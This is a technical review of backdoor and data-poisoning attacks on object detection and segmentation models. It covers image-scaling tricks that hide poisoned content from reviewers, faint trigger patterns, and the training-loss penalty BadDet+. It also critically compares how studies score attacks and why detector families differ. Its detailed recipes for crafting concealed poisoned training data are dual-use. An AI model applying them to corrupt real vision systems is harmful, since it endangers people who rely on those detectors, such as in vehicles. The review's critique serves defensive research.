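This is possible because shrinking can ignore most of a picture. Simple linear interpolation computes each new pixel from at most four old ones. If the software reduces a picture to a fifth of its width and height, at least 21 of every 25 original pixels have no effect on the result. An attacker can change the few pixels that count and leave the large picture looking almost normal. The method searches for the smallest change $\Delta$ to a large picture $S$ that makes it shrink to a chosen small picture $T$:

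$$\min_{\Delta} \lVert \Delta \rVert_2^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad \lVert \mathrm{scale}(S + \Delta) - T \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

No pixel of the shrunken picture may differ from $T$ by more than $\varepsilon$. The trick works better when the large picture is much larger than $T$. When it was three times the width and height of $T$, a faint outline of the hidden content was visible on close inspection. The outline was harder to see at five times.

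In the disappearance attack, $T$ is a photograph that includes someone wearing the trigger, a blue T-shirt with a cartoon bear. To make $S$, the attacker erases that person with an editing tool, fills the gap with background and annotates everything else. A reviewer might see a bicycle and one other person, both with correct boxes. Once the image is shrunk, the person in the blue T-shirt reappears without a box, so the model is trained to treat them as background. For misclassification, the attacker puts a dining table where the person stood and labels it correctly. Once the image is shrunk, the box labelled "dining table" surrounds the person.

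These annotations are therefore correct for the picture the reviewer sees but wrong for the one the detector learns from. The two pictures must match everywhere else. When Ma and colleagues hid $T$ in an unrelated photograph, the boxes no longer fitted the shrunken scene, and the misclassification attack failed almost completely. The disappearance attack still worked, but the detector often missed other people and objects such as bicycles too.

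Ma and colleagues poisoned only 20 of 14,041 VOC training images, or 0.14%, and tested YOLOv4 on 16 videos. The attack's success depended on which 20 images they used. It hid the person in the T-shirt in 59.0% of cases with one random set and 94.3% with another. They then chose sets with mostly front views, spread evenly across scenes, and three of these averaged between 90.0% and 94.3%. The best of the three has the same average as the better random set, 94.26%, so it may be the same set, and they may have derived the selection rule from it. The poisoned photographs also seem to come from the same six kinds of scene as the test videos, which probably made the task easier.

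The attacker doesn't control training but must know the detector's input size and the function that shrinks the images. Ma and colleagues argue that this requirement is realistic because most people use one of a few standard settings. An attacker unsure of the size could prepare a separate set of poisoned images for each of three common sizes, about 60 images in all.

The paper also tested existing programs designed to detect this resizing trick. The best-balanced one missed 38.2% of the altered pictures and wrongly flagged 17.6% of normal ones. At those rates, running it on the whole training set would catch about 12 of the 20 poisoned pictures and raise roughly 2,500 false alarms. All the error rates are multiples of 1/34, which suggests a small test. The attack assumes that reviewers look only at the original pictures. Looking at them after resizing would be a much simpler check, because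 the person without a box would be clearly visible.

### Correct labels on a classifier

Cheng and colleagues' disappearance attack cannot work on an ordinary image classifier, because a single label applies to the whole picture and leaves no unlabelled region for the trigger.

An attacker who wants to keep the labels correct can instead add the trigger to pictures that already belong to the target class. If that class is "cat", the network can recognise the pictures by the cats' ears and whiskers, so learning the trigger barely helps to classify them. At test time, the trigger must also outweigh the features of whatever the picture really shows, such as a truck. This may be why attacks on classifiers need more poisoned images when they keep the labels correct.

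The hair dryer attack also puts triggers on correctly labelled examples of the target class. Its task at test time is easier, however, because the attacker puts the trigger on empty background, where it doesn't have to outweigh the features of a truck.

Other attacks on classifiers alter an image so that its features inside the network resemble those of an image from a different class. According to Ma and colleagues, the attacker must know the part of the network that computes those features, and later training must not change that part much. The method therefore works only against victims who adapt an existing network.

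The resizing trick came from attacks on classifiers, where it is simpler to use because the attacker has to account for only one label per image. A picture of one person can turn into a picture of another when it is shrunk. On a detector, every box in the large picture must still fit the small one, so Ma and colleagues had to build a matching copy of each scene.

### Triggers too faint to see

Shin (2024), in *Mask-based Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection*, replaced the visible patch with a very slight change to the pixels inside an object's box:

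$$T(x) = x + \mu(o) \odot g(x), \qquad \lVert g(x) \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon$$

Here $g$ is a small network that produces a pattern for each image $x$. The mask $\mu(o)$ is 1 inside the chosen box and 0 elsewhere, so the pattern affects only that object. The limit $\epsilon$ was 0.02 for Faster R-CNN and 0.01 for YOLOv3 and YOLOv5. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do, no pixel changes by more than 2% of the full range. AnywhereDoor allowed changes of up to 5%.

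This attack requires control over training. The attacker trains the pattern network and the detector together, giving equal weight to clean and triggered images. Once the pattern network stabilizes, the attacker freezes it and continues training the detector. To make the detector miss marked objects, the attacker deletes their boxes from the training labels.

Overlapping objects cause a problem. If a marked person stands in front of an unmarked bus, part of the pattern falls inside the bus's box, but the detector still has to find the bus. Shin therefore marks every object that overlaps a marked one, then every object that overlaps those, and so on. In a crowded picture, an attacker who chose one person could remove a whole group.

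On VOC, 98.3% of marked objects disappeared with Faster R-CNN, 99.4% with YOLOv3 and 99.9% with YOLOv5. The misclassification attack succeeded on 95.0% to 96.5% of objects, and the generation attack on 87.1% to 95.2% of triggers. Average precision on clean images fell by at most 1.2 points at an IoU threshold of 0.5. The main results do not include an unpoisoned detector tested on the same altered images, so they do not show how much of the effect comes from the pattern alone.

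The faint pattern conceals the attack from people who look at the images at test time. Shin warns that a change confined to one box can still stand out against a plain background, which is why the limit on the change has to be so small. The pattern does not help to conceal the training set, because the attacker delivers a finished model and the customer never sees the altered images or deleted boxes.

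In *Twin Trigger Generative Networks for Backdoor Attacks against Object Detection*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) used a training trigger that people inspecting the training set could not see. They used a different, visible trigger at test time, so finding one would not reveal the other.

They designed both patterns with the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of waves. Low frequencies represent gradual changes in brightness and high frequencies represent sharp edges. A small white square has sharp edges, and a program can look for the unusual high frequencies they create. The first pattern-making network therefore filters out high frequencies, which spreads the trigger thinly across the whole image. It learns by minimising

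$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log(1 - p_i) + \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MSE}}$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that a separate classifier gives to image $i$ being poisoned, and $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MSE}}$ is the squared difference between the original and altered pixels. The first term rewards the network for fooling the classifier and the second for changing little.

A second network generates the visible pattern. It learns to reduce the size and confidence of the backdoored detector's predicted boxes and to match the effect of the invisible pattern.

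With 20% of COCO's training images poisoned, the invisible pattern lowered YOLOv5's mAP at a threshold of 0.5 from 54.7 to 8.5, a relative drop of 84.5%. The visible pattern lowered it to 16.4, a drop of 70.0%. An unpoisoned detector's mAP fell by less than 4% with either pattern. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the drops were 3.7% and 4.1%, so the backdoor had almost no effect.

The evidence for concealment is weaker than the evidence for the attack. The classifier that the first network was trained to fool detected 87% of images with the BadNets trigger but an average of only 32% across seven earlier attacks, so evading it is fairly weak evidence of concealment. Li, Liu and colleagues also set the width and height of every box in a poisoned image to zero, so a search for zeros would find all the poisoned images, however faint the trigger. The same search exposes Luo and colleagues' attack.

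The access they assume is also unclear. They describe an attacker who can poison data and submit test images to the finished detector but knows nothing about its design. Yet the second network is trained by gradient descent on a loss that depends on the detector's output, and computing that gradient normally requires the detector's weights.

### Measuring how much an image has changed

Researchers often support claims of invisibility with scores that compare an altered image with its original. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is based on the mean squared error (MSE) over all pixels. With brightness from 0 to 255, it is

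$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{255^2}{\mathrm{MSE}}$$

Higher PSNR values mean smaller changes. PSNR is about 40 if every pixel is off by 2.5 levels and about 20 if every pixel is off by 25.

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and structure, usually in small windows across the two images. For a pair of windows $x$ and $y$, the standard formula is

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(x,y) = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y + c_1)(2\sigma_{xy} + c_2)}{(\mu_x^2 + \mu_y^2 + c_1)(\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + c_2)}$$

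where $\mu$ is a window's average brightness, $\sigma^2$ its variance, $\sigma_{xy}$ the covariance of the two windows, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical images score 1. Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) passes both images through a neural network and measures the distance between their internal features, as an approximation of human judgement. Lower LPIPS values mean more similar images.

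Zhang and colleagues used all three scores to compare BADSEG with earlier attacks on segmentation.

| Attack | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Li and colleagues' "hidden" attack | 10.7 | 0.733 | 0.232 |
| Influencer | 24.5 | 0.987 | 0.043 |
| Object-free | 28.5 | 0.965 | 0.028 |
| BADSEG, road becomes car | 35.0 | 0.987 | 0.017 |
| BADSEG, sidewalk becomes road | 37.4 | 0.994 | 0.004 |
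| BADSEG, car becomes person | 40.1 | 0.995 | 0.004 |
| BADSEG, car becomes road | 40.4 | 0.995 | 0.003 |
| BADSEG, conditional | 42.7 | 0.995 | 0.015 |
| BADSEG, instance-level | 52.3 | 0.999 | 0.001 |

BADSEG's triggers are small and partly transparent, which explains much of its advantage. In the attack that turns cars into road, the trigger is an eighth as wide as the car and has a strength of 0.4. Halving the strength to 0.2 reduced the share of intended pixels changed only from 94.3% to 89.4%.

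The PSNR of 10.7 that Zhang and colleagues report for the "hidden" attack is lower than its original trigger could produce. If a trigger replaces a fraction $q$ of an image, the mean squared error cannot exceed $q \times 255^2$, so PSNR cannot fall below $-10\log_{10} q$. Li, Li and colleagues' trigger, a line eight pixels thick along the top of the image, covers 1.6% of an image 512 pixels high, so PSNR must be at least 18. A score of 10.7 requires changes to at least 8.4% of the image. Zhang and colleagues probably used a larger trigger or calculated the score on a different scale. A different trigger might also help explain why the attack worked on only 18% of pixels in their re-run.

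PSNR also averages over the whole image, so a small trigger scores well even if it is obvious. An opaque black 10 × 10 pixel square would be easy to see on a white van, but in a 512 × 1,024 pixel image its PSNR would be at least 37 dB, better than BADSEG's attack that turns road into cars. The instance-level attack probably scores highest partly because it marks one car instead of all of them.

A reviewer normally doesn't have the original image and has to judge whether each image looks suspicious on its own. Adding a person in a blue T-shirt changes thousands of pixels and would give a poor PSNR, but a person in a street looks ordinary. The motorcycle in ConSeg also looks ordinary if the attacker pastes it in convincingly. A faint geometric shape repeated on many cars might attract more attention than either.

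None of the three scores measures changes to the labels, which is their most serious omission. In the street scene used earlier to explain mIoU, two cars cover 8% of the picture. An attacker who relabels both as road changes 8% of the label map without changing PSNR. A reviewer who laid the label map over the picture would see a car labeled as road, even though Zhang and colleagues describe poisoned images from the instance-level attack as visually indistinguishable from clean ones. BADSEG's main results come from training sets in which about a fifth of the images were poisoned, so even a small random sample would probably contain several of them.

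## Do the published success rates measure the intended error?

A fall in mAP is weak evidence that objects have disappeared, because a detector can lose half its score while still finding every one of them. Suppose that a test contains ten objects of one class. A detector finds all ten with a confidence of 0.8 and reports nothing else, so its average precision is 1.0. Now suppose that a trigger makes the same detector add ten false boxes with a confidence of 0.9. The scorer then reaches the false boxes first. After the $k$th correct box, precision and recall are

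$$P_k = \frac{k}{10 + k}, \qquad R_k = \frac{k}{10}$$

Precision rises from 1/11 at the first correct box to 10/20 at the last. Interpolated average precision uses the best precision at or beyond each recall level, which here is always the final 0.5, so it falls from 1.0 to 0.5 even though the model still detects every object.

| Output for the ten objects | Average precision | Objects with a correct box |
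|---|---|---|
| Ten correct boxes at 0.8 | 1.0 | 10 |
| The same, plus ten false boxes at 0.9 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Five correct boxes at 0.8, five objects missed | 0.5 | 5 |
| Ten correct boxes at 0.1 | 1.0 | 10, but none above a threshold of 0.5 |

The second and third detectors have the same score, but only the third has lost any objects. The last row has the opposite problem, since a trigger could push every object below the confidence threshold that a car uses without changing the score. This is possible because average precision depends on how the boxes rank by confidence, not on the confidence values themselves.

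The average precision figures that Luo and colleagues report rule out one harmless explanation, that the trigger only shifted the boxes slightly. Small shifts would have changed the score at an IoU threshold of 0.5 very little, but it was 60% to 73% lower than the clean models' score on the same triggered images. The main mAP was 66% to 78% lower. Extra boxes or wrong classes could still account for part of the drop.

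Researchers still use mAP in this way. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift*, from August 2026, counts an attack as successful if mAP at a threshold of 0.5 is above 0.6 on ordinary images and below 0.05 on triggered ones. In the ten-object example, 20 high-confidence false boxes per object would be enough to bring mAP below 0.05. The paper applies the same limit to attacks that hide objects and attacks that add false ones.

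### Counting objects one at a time

Dunnett and colleagues re-ran several attacks on COCO in 2026 and counted individual objects. For disappearance attacks, they defined ASR as the share of triggered objects for which the detector no longer reports the original class with an IoU of at least 0.5. They tested Faster R-CNN, DINO and FCOS, a one-stage detector that predicts a box from each point on its feature grid. They also tried a variant of Luo and colleagues' attack that deletes the annotations of marked objects instead of setting the boxes' width and height to zero.

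| | Faster R-CNN | FCOS | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean detector: mAP on ordinary images | 37.0 | 39.2 | 50.4 |
| Luo and colleagues' attack: mAP on ordinary images | 20.4 | 37.6 | 41.6 |
| Luo and colleagues' attack: mAP on triggered images | 3.8 | 4.9 | 0.2 |
| Luo and colleagues' attack: objects that disappeared | 44.4% | 28.7% | 97.9% |
| Variant with deleted boxes: mAP on ordinary images | 36.6 | 37.3 | 38.0 |
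| Variant with deleted boxes: objects that disappeared | 39.7% | 35.1% | 97.4% |

The attack worked on all three detectors when measured by mAP on triggered images, but when success was counted per object, it worked on DINO and failed on most objects with the other two.

Dunnett and colleagues often found duplicate boxes on a marked object and "phantom" boxes close to it when they inspected the output. Both can push correct boxes down the ranking, as in the ten-object example. Dunnett and colleagues suspect that the zero-sized annotations cause these extra boxes. Such an annotation still has a centre and a class, so it may teach the detector that a bus is present but not where it ends.

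This explanation is plausible but probably incomplete. The paper shows examples of the extra boxes but doesn't count them, and these scores would require a great many. If a detector still finds six of ten marked objects, about 90 false boxes must score higher than those six before average precision drops to 0.04. The paper also gives no triggered mAP for the variant with deleted boxes, which would have tested whether the zeros cause the problem. That variant made slightly more objects disappear on FCOS and slightly fewer on Faster R-CNN, so the zeros are not the main reason so many objects stayed visible.

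The scoring may have widened the gap. In Luo and colleagues' test, every object in the image carries a trigger. If the re-test calculated mAP the same way, its mAP and ASR come from different images, because the researchers put a trigger on one object at a time when measuring ASR.

The other is confidence. Dunnett and colleagues state how much overlap a box needs to count as a detection, but not how much confidence. If they counted very weak boxes, an object whose confidence had dropped from 0.9 to 0.1 would still count as detected, although most systems would ignore it. Chan and colleagues counted such an object as gone in BadDet. The 44% and 29% success rates could be too low for a system with an ordinary confidence threshold. Still, Dunnett and colleagues' own attack made at least 97% of objects disappear under the same rule, so a high score was possible.

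The rates are also higher because an object that the detector would have missed anyway counts as a success, and the COCO results don't report how many objects a clean detector misses. Cheng and colleagues avoided this problem by putting test triggers only on objects that the detector had already found correctly.

The re-run attack was also much easier to notice than the original. On Faster R-CNN, it lowered mAP on ordinary images by 16.6 points, compared with 0.5 in Luo and colleagues' test. Deleting the zero-sized boxes restored the score to within half a point of the clean detector's, which suggests that this training software handled such boxes badly. On DINO, where the attack hid nearly everything, mAP fell by 8.8 points. A customer who knew DINO's normal score would have grounds to reject that model.

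### Two labels on one object

For misclassification attacks, the usual ASR counts an object as a success even if it keeps its correct label alongside the attacker's. Dunnett and colleagues therefore add the true detection rate (TDR), the share of triggered objects that the detector still reports under their original class. For $n$ triggered objects with original classes $y_i$ and a target class $t$,

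$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[\text{a box of class } t \text{ matches object } i], \qquad \mathrm{TDR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[\text{a box of class } y_i \text{ matches object } i]$$

where a box matches if its IoU with the object is at least 0.5. There are four possible outcomes for each object:

| | Detector reports the attacker's class | Detector does not report it |
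|---|---|---|
| **Detector reports the true class** | Two labels | Attack fails |
| **Detector does not report the true class** | True label replaced | Object missing, or given some other class |

ASR for misclassification is the sum of the left column, and TDR is the sum of the top row. The attacker wants only the error in the bottom left cell. ASR and TDR are enough to estimate the share of objects in that cell, because it lies between ASR minus TDR and 100% minus TDR. These limits are almost equal when ASR is close to 100%.

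| BadDet's regional misclassification, re-run on COCO | Faster R-CNN | FCOS | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR | 99.5% | 99.5% | 99.3% |
| TDR | 44.7% | 75.9% | 58.3% |
| True label replaced (calculated) | about 55% | about 24% | about 41% |

On FCOS, ASR is above 99%, but only a quarter of the objects end up with the target label alone. Most of the others get two labels, because non-maximum suppression keeps both boxes when their classes differ. These double labels are avoidable, since TDR was between 1.5% and 3.2% with Dunnett and colleagues' training penalty.

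How much a surviving correct label protects the victim depends on the software that uses the detections. If a car's planning system receives both "stop sign" and "speed limit sign" for the same place, it might keep only the label with higher confidence. TDR does not compare the two confidence scores, so a correct label counts the same whether its confidence is low or high.

Besides ASR, Chan and colleagues scored the output on triggered images against the original annotations, which gave them a way to look for surviving labels. Average precision on this test should be low if the attack replaced the original labels, but it would stay high for cars if the detector still reported every car as a car. This score is again an average over the whole dataset, so it cannot show what share of objects had two labels.

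### The size of the trigger

The attack by Cheng and colleagues trains the detector to treat the trigger as background, using patches of one fixed size in both training and testing. A real attacker might not be able to control how large the trigger appears, because a sticker looks smaller as the car carrying it drives away. Dunnett and colleagues tested the same trained models with the original fixed trigger and with a trigger scaled to each object. They also trained new models on background patches of random sizes. The table gives the share of objects that disappeared.

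| Patches in training | Trigger in the test | Faster R-CNN | FCOS | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One size | Fixed | 61.8% | 56.0% | 50.7% |
| One size | Scaled to the object | 38.2% | 33.4% | 32.2% |
| Random sizes | Fixed | 61.6% | 53.1% | 78.2% |
| Random sizes | Scaled to the object | 61.9% | 55.2% | 79.9% |

Scaling the trigger lowered the original attack's success rate by 19 to 24 percentage points. Training with random trigger sizes removed this weakness and required no access to the victim's training procedure, so the attack remained poison-only. On DINO, though, random sizes lowered mAP on ordinary images to 38.5, compared with 44.1 for the fixed-size version and 50.4 for a clean detector.

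Even with the fixed trigger, the rate on Faster R-CNN was well below the 77.0% that Cheng and colleagues reported in 2023. This may be partly because they left small and undetected objects out of their test.

### What else the re-test changed

Dunnett and colleagues used one protocol for every attack, which makes comparisons between the attacks fairer but means that none of the tests exactly replicates the original experiment. Of the three detectors in the COCO re-test, only Faster R-CNN also appears in Luo and colleagues' paper.

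The two studies also used different triggers. Luo and colleagues used a white patch covering 1% of the object's box, while Dunnett and colleagues used a blue square with sides a tenth of the object's shorter dimension, up to 24 pixels. On a 500 × 400 pixel object, the white patch covers 2,000 pixels and the blue square covers 576. In a separate test on traffic signs, four other colours and patterns worked about as well as the blue square or better, so the difference in colour probably matters less than the difference in size.

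The re-test also left out objects whose shorter side was below 40 pixels, because they would need a trigger smaller than 4 pixels. This should have helped Luo and colleagues' attack, which had worked least well on small objects.

The poisoning rate used in the re-test is less certain. Dunnett and colleagues say that they kept each attack's default rate, but they list 25% for Luo and colleagues, whose preprint gives 5%. If the re-test used 25%, it poisoned five times as many objects, which should have made the attack stronger on triggered images and easier to notice on ordinary ones. The low disappearance rates on Faster R-CNN and FCOS would then be stronger evidence against the original claim. In the traffic-sign tests, poisoning rates above 25% improved the attack on FCOS, but no rate brought it close to the attack that uses the training penalty.

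These choices can also raise a success rate. For regional misclassification on COCO with Faster R-CNN, Chan and colleagues originally reported 62.8%, and the re-test found 99.5%. Chan and colleagues had attributed their low figure to COCO's many small objects, and the re-test excluded the smallest. It also put the trigger in the centre of the object instead of the top left corner and may have accepted less confident boxes. The higher rate could come from a stronger backdoor or from more generous scoring, and we can't tell which from the two percentages alone.

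Raising the overlap threshold makes disappearance attacks look more successful and misclassification attacks look less successful, because fewer boxes count as detections. For Dunnett and colleagues' own attack, however, ASR and TDR hardly changed between thresholds of 0.5 and 0.8.

Other papers count different things. *DETOUR* and AnywhereDoor, by Lu and colleagues, use a separate success formula for each of the attacker's goals. *CIS-BA* (2025), whose trigger is a particular arrangement of two objects, such as a person and an umbrella, counts video frames. When the attack has two victims, a frame counts as a success only if both show the intended error. The paper also reports a false trigger rate, the share of frames without the trigger arrangement in which the error occurs anyway. Few other attack papers check for this, even though an attack that activates by accident is easier to discover.

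### An 18% success rate in segmentation

The gap between the original result and a re-test is even wider for segmentation. In 2021, the "hidden" attack by Li, Li and colleagues, which used a black line as its trigger, changed between 78% and nearly 100% of the intended pixels. In the BADSEG benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, it changed 18.2%.

Zhang and colleagues re-implemented this attack and two others with consistent training settings, using the ConvNeXt-T network on BDD100K's driving scenes. They classed all three as attacks that turn an object into background. Li, Li and colleagues had used older networks and the more varied ADE20K dataset, and none of their attacks turned only cars into road. Zhang and colleagues therefore changed the network, the images and the task at once, and they do not explain which change mattered.

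The trigger's position may partly explain this, since the black line at the top of the picture is far from most cars. But BADSEG's own trigger still worked on 70% of pixels when placed outside the car, and the black line had worked from the top of the picture in 2021.

Cropping is another possible explanation, though nobody has tested it. Segmentation software often trains on random sections of each image. A section that misses the top edge would contain the false labels but no line, so the network would learn that the line is irrelevant. Until somebody varies these conditions separately, the 18% shows only that the attack failed in one new setting, not that the 2021 figures were wrong.

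To score an attack, Zhang and colleagues count only pixels of the victim class, whereas Li, Li and colleagues count every pixel in the attacks that replace the whole map. Zhang and colleagues also calculate mIoU for all the other pixels in triggered images, to check whether the rest of the scene stays correct. When BADSEG turned cars into road on ConvNeXt-T, this score was 62.8, compared with 63.1 for the same model on ordinary images. The COCO re-test of detectors has no equivalent figure for unmarked objects.

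A success rate that counts changed pixels gives large objects most of the weight. For example, a street scene might contain one nearby car of 9,400 pixels and six distant cars of 100 pixels each. An attack that erases only the nearby car changes 94% of the car pixels but hides only one of the seven cars. An attack that changes 94% of the pixels of each car would get the same score, but it might hide all seven or leave a visible strip of each. Also reporting the number of hidden objects would distinguish these cases.

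### What a comparable test would report

For results from different papers to be comparable, each would need to include:

- the share of triggered objects that lose their true label and, for misclassification, the share that gain the attacker's label, with the confidence and overlap thresholds for both;
- the same figures for an unpoisoned model on the same triggered images;
- accuracy on unmarked objects in those images, and the number of extra boxes;
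- the size and position of the trigger, which objects the test excludes, and how many objects carry the trigger at once;
- the poisoning rate, with a statement of whether it counts images or objects.

A single-label classifier needs far fewer measurements than a detector, because the attacker's label always replaces the true one and there are no boxes or other objects to check. If target-class images are excluded, one attack success rate is enough to measure the trigger's effect, and clean accuracy measures performance on images without the trigger.

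## Why do results differ between model families?

The same poisoned images can affect one detector far more than another. In the COCO re-test, Luo and colleagues' attack hid 98% of marked objects from DINO but only 29% from FCOS. Dunnett and colleagues suggest that such differences come partly from an ordinary training step that matches the detector's predictions to true objects.

### Four ways to match predictions to objects

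Detectors differ in how many predictions they match to one object during training.

Faster R-CNN and FCOS match predictions to objects differently during training. In the final stage of Faster R-CNN, a proposed region normally counts as a match if its overlap (IoU) with a true box is at least 0.5, so dozens of regions can match a single bus. FCOS matches by position, so several points of its feature grid near the centre of the bus are trained to detect it.

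DINO allows only one match per object. It looks for the pairing $\pi$ of objects with predictions that has the lowest total cost:

$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\min_{\pi} \sum_i C(i, \pi(i))$$

The cost $C$ is low when the prediction has the right class and a well-placed box. Training pushes every other prediction on the bus, however accurate, toward "no object".

YOLOv5 matches by shape, comparing each true box with a set of template boxes called anchors. MMYOLO's *Algorithm principles and implementation with YOLOv5*, the documentation for an open-source version of the detector, works through an example with an object 36 pixels wide and 24 high. For an anchor of width $w_a$ and height $h_a$, the software calculates the worst mismatch in either dimension:

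$$r = \max\left(\frac{w}{w_a},\; \frac{w_a}{w},\; \frac{h}{h_a},\; \frac{h_a}{h}\right)$$

The three anchors measure 15 × 5, 24 × 16 and 16 × 24 pixels, which gives mismatches of 4.8, 1.5 and 2.25. The usual limit is 4, so only the second and third anchors match. The rule then selects the grid cell containing the object's centre and the two nearest neighbouring cells. Two anchors in three cells make six matched predictions for one object, and the detector's coarser grids can add more.

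### Does a single match remove the old label?

Dunnett and colleagues argue that a misclassification attack removes the true label more easily when a detector uses one-to-one matching, because the whole classification loss for a marked object falls on one prediction. Matching many predictions to the object spreads the loss across them, so a single prediction that keeps the true label adds little to the total.

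A rough calculation shows why the number of predictions could matter. Suppose each of $k$ overlapping predictions independently drops the true label with probability 0.95. The label disappears only if all of them drop it, which has probability $0.95^k$, or 95% for one prediction, 74% for six and 36% for twenty. Real predictions on the same object are not independent, so the true effect should be smaller.

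Dunnett and colleagues tested BadDet's regional misclassification attack on the broad sign classes of the Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset (MTSD). They added digital triggers high on the sign, low on the sign, or in both places, trained a separate model for each arrangement, and averaged the results. They also tried random positions. The table gives ASR and TDR (the share of signs with triggers that the model still detects as their true class).

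| Detector | Matches per object | Classification loss | ASR, fixed positions | TDR, fixed positions | TDR, random positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | Several | Focal | 93.3% | 34.5% | 67.0% |
| Faster R-CNN | Several | Cross-entropy | 95.7% | 85.7% | 97.9% |
| DINO | One | Focal | 94.1% | 5.8% | 14.4% |
| YOLOv5 | Several | Binary cross-entropy | 96.6% | 3.1% | 7.6% |

FCOS, Faster R-CNN and DINO behave as the hypothesis predicts. YOLOv5 would too if it matched one prediction to each object, as Dunnett and colleagues state it does. But Ultralytics, which develops YOLOv5, states in its documentation that the model can assign a true box to more than one anchor, which agrees with MMYOLO's account. YOLOv5 therefore allows several matches per object, even though it dropped the true label most reliably.

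DINO's results on COCO are also hard to reconcile with the hypothesis. DINO kept the true label on 58% of marked objects there, compared with 45% for Faster R-CNN. It uses the same matching rule on both datasets, so something else must explain why its results differ between them.

One possible reason is the share of objects that the attacker altered. Chan and colleagues originally put a trigger on every eligible object in a poisoned image, but the re-test marked only one. COCO photographs average about seven objects, so marking one object in 30% of the images alters only about 4% of all objects. The traffic-sign experiments suggest that this share matters. As Dunnett and colleagues poisoned more images, DINO and YOLOv5 produced fewer duplicate labels, while FCOS and Faster R-CNN still produced some at a poisoning rate of 100%. One-to-one matching may help the attacker only when the training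 set contains enough marked objects. The trigger's position also differed between the experiments, and on COCO it was always at the object's centre.

Dunnett and colleagues offer a second explanation for YOLOv5, based on its loss function. Suppose that a prediction gives the original class a probability $p$ after the attacker has changed the label. The losses for that class are

$$\ell_{\mathrm{BCE}} = -\log(1 - p), \qquad \ell_{\mathrm{focal}} = -p^{\gamma} \log(1 - p)$$

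where BCE is binary cross-entropy and $\gamma$ is usually 2. (Focal loss also has a constant weight, which the formula leaves out.) At $p = 0.1$, the focal loss is a hundred times smaller. It is designed to ignore predictions that are already nearly right, so it does little to remove a faint trace of the old label. YOLOv5's loss continues to push that trace down.

This explanation fits YOLOv5 but not the other detectors. DINO, which uses focal loss, dropped nearly as many true labels as YOLOv5, while Faster R-CNN, which does not use it, kept the most. The four detectors differ in too many ways to separate the effects of matching and loss. Training one detector twice, with only its matching rule changed, would be a much better test.

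YOLOv5's TDR can also depend on whether the software lets a box keep more than one label. According to MMYOLO, YOLOv5 scores each class separately, so one box can receive two labels. The usual settings allow this when researchers measure mAP but keep only the best label in practical use. A TDR measured with the evaluation setting could therefore include extra labels that users wouldn't normally see.

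### No stable ranking for disappearance

The order changes again for attacks that hide signs. The next table gives the share of marked MTSD signs that disappeared, first with triggers in fixed positions and then with triggers in random ones. Morph, a 2024 attack, inserts extra marked objects into empty parts of the training images. The last row is BadDet+, which Dunnett and colleagues designed.

| Attack | FCOS | Faster R-CNN | DINO | YOLOv5 |
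|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues, zero-sized boxes | 61.9% / 32.8% | 4.0% / 0.0% | 28.0% / 8.1% | 65.3% / 22.6% |
| Variant with deleted boxes | 59.0% / 27.5% | 4.2% / 3.9% | 94.4% / 87.2% | 65.1% / 17.3% |
| Morph | 13.2% / 7.4% | 12.9% / 4.2% | 64.3% / 57.4% | 54.4% / 49.5% |
| BadDet+ | 93.8% / 83.7% | 94.9% / 89.4% | 97.8% / 92.3% | 93.0% / 87.1% |

A detector that resists a backdoor attack well on one dataset may be a poor choice for another. On COCO, Luo and colleagues' attack hid 44% of objects from Faster R-CNN and 29% from FCOS, and DINO was by far the most vulnerable of the three. On traffic signs, the attack hid 62% from FCOS, 28% from DINO and only 4% from Faster R-CNN.

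Deleting the boxes of marked signs instead of setting their width and height to zero raised the attack's success rate on DINO from 28% to 94%. This may be because DINO matches every annotation to a prediction, even if they do not overlap. It therefore still matches a zero-sized stop sign annotation to a prediction and trains that prediction to report "stop sign", which does not happen when the annotation is deleted. But DINO uses the same matching rule on COCO, where the two versions hid 98% and 97% of objects, so the rule is at best part of the explanation.

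Dunnett and colleagues explain more generally why objects are hard to hide. Once the attacker removes an annotation, the predictions on that object count as background, along with many others, and the marked object contributes only a small part of the training signal. They say this makes disappearance consistently harder than misclassification unless the attacker also changes the loss. That does not hold for DINO on traffic signs, where deleting boxes hid 94% of the marked signs and BadDet's misclassification attack succeeded at the same rate.

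The 0.0% for Faster R-CNN looks suspicious because it means the detector found every marked sign in the test. That would be much easier if the test counted detections with very low confidence. If it did, Faster R-CNN's low disappearance rates and high TDR would both come partly from boxes that most real systems would discard.

### A penalty on every overlapping box

BadDet+ penalises predicted boxes that still give a marked object its true class. For detectors that score each class separately, the penalty is

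$$\mathcal{P}_{\mathrm{atk}} = \sum_{i\,:\,m_i = 1} \;\; \sum_{j\,:\,\mathrm{IoU}(\hat{b}_j,\, b_i) > \kappa} -\log\big[1 - \sigma(z_{j,y_i} - \tau)\big]$$

$m_i = 1$ means that object $i$ carries the trigger, $b_i$ is its true box and $\hat{b}_j$ is a predicted box. The function $\sigma$ turns $z_{j,y_i}$, the raw score for the true class, into a number between 0 and 1. The attacker sets the overlap threshold $\kappa$ and the confidence boundary $\tau$. If $\tau$ is zero, each term is a penalty of $-\log(1 - p)$, where $p$ is the detector's confidence in the true class. This penalty is 2.30 at a confidence of 90%, 0.69 at 50% and 0.11 at 10%.

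In Faster R-CNN, the classes compete for a total probability of 1, so the attack replaces the raw score with a comparison between the true class and all the others:

$$s = \log \frac{p}{1 - p}$$

where $p$ is the probability that the detector gives to the true class for that box.

The penalty sums over every box that overlaps the object, whether or not the detector's own rule matched that box to the object. Duplicate boxes with the true label therefore always raise the loss.

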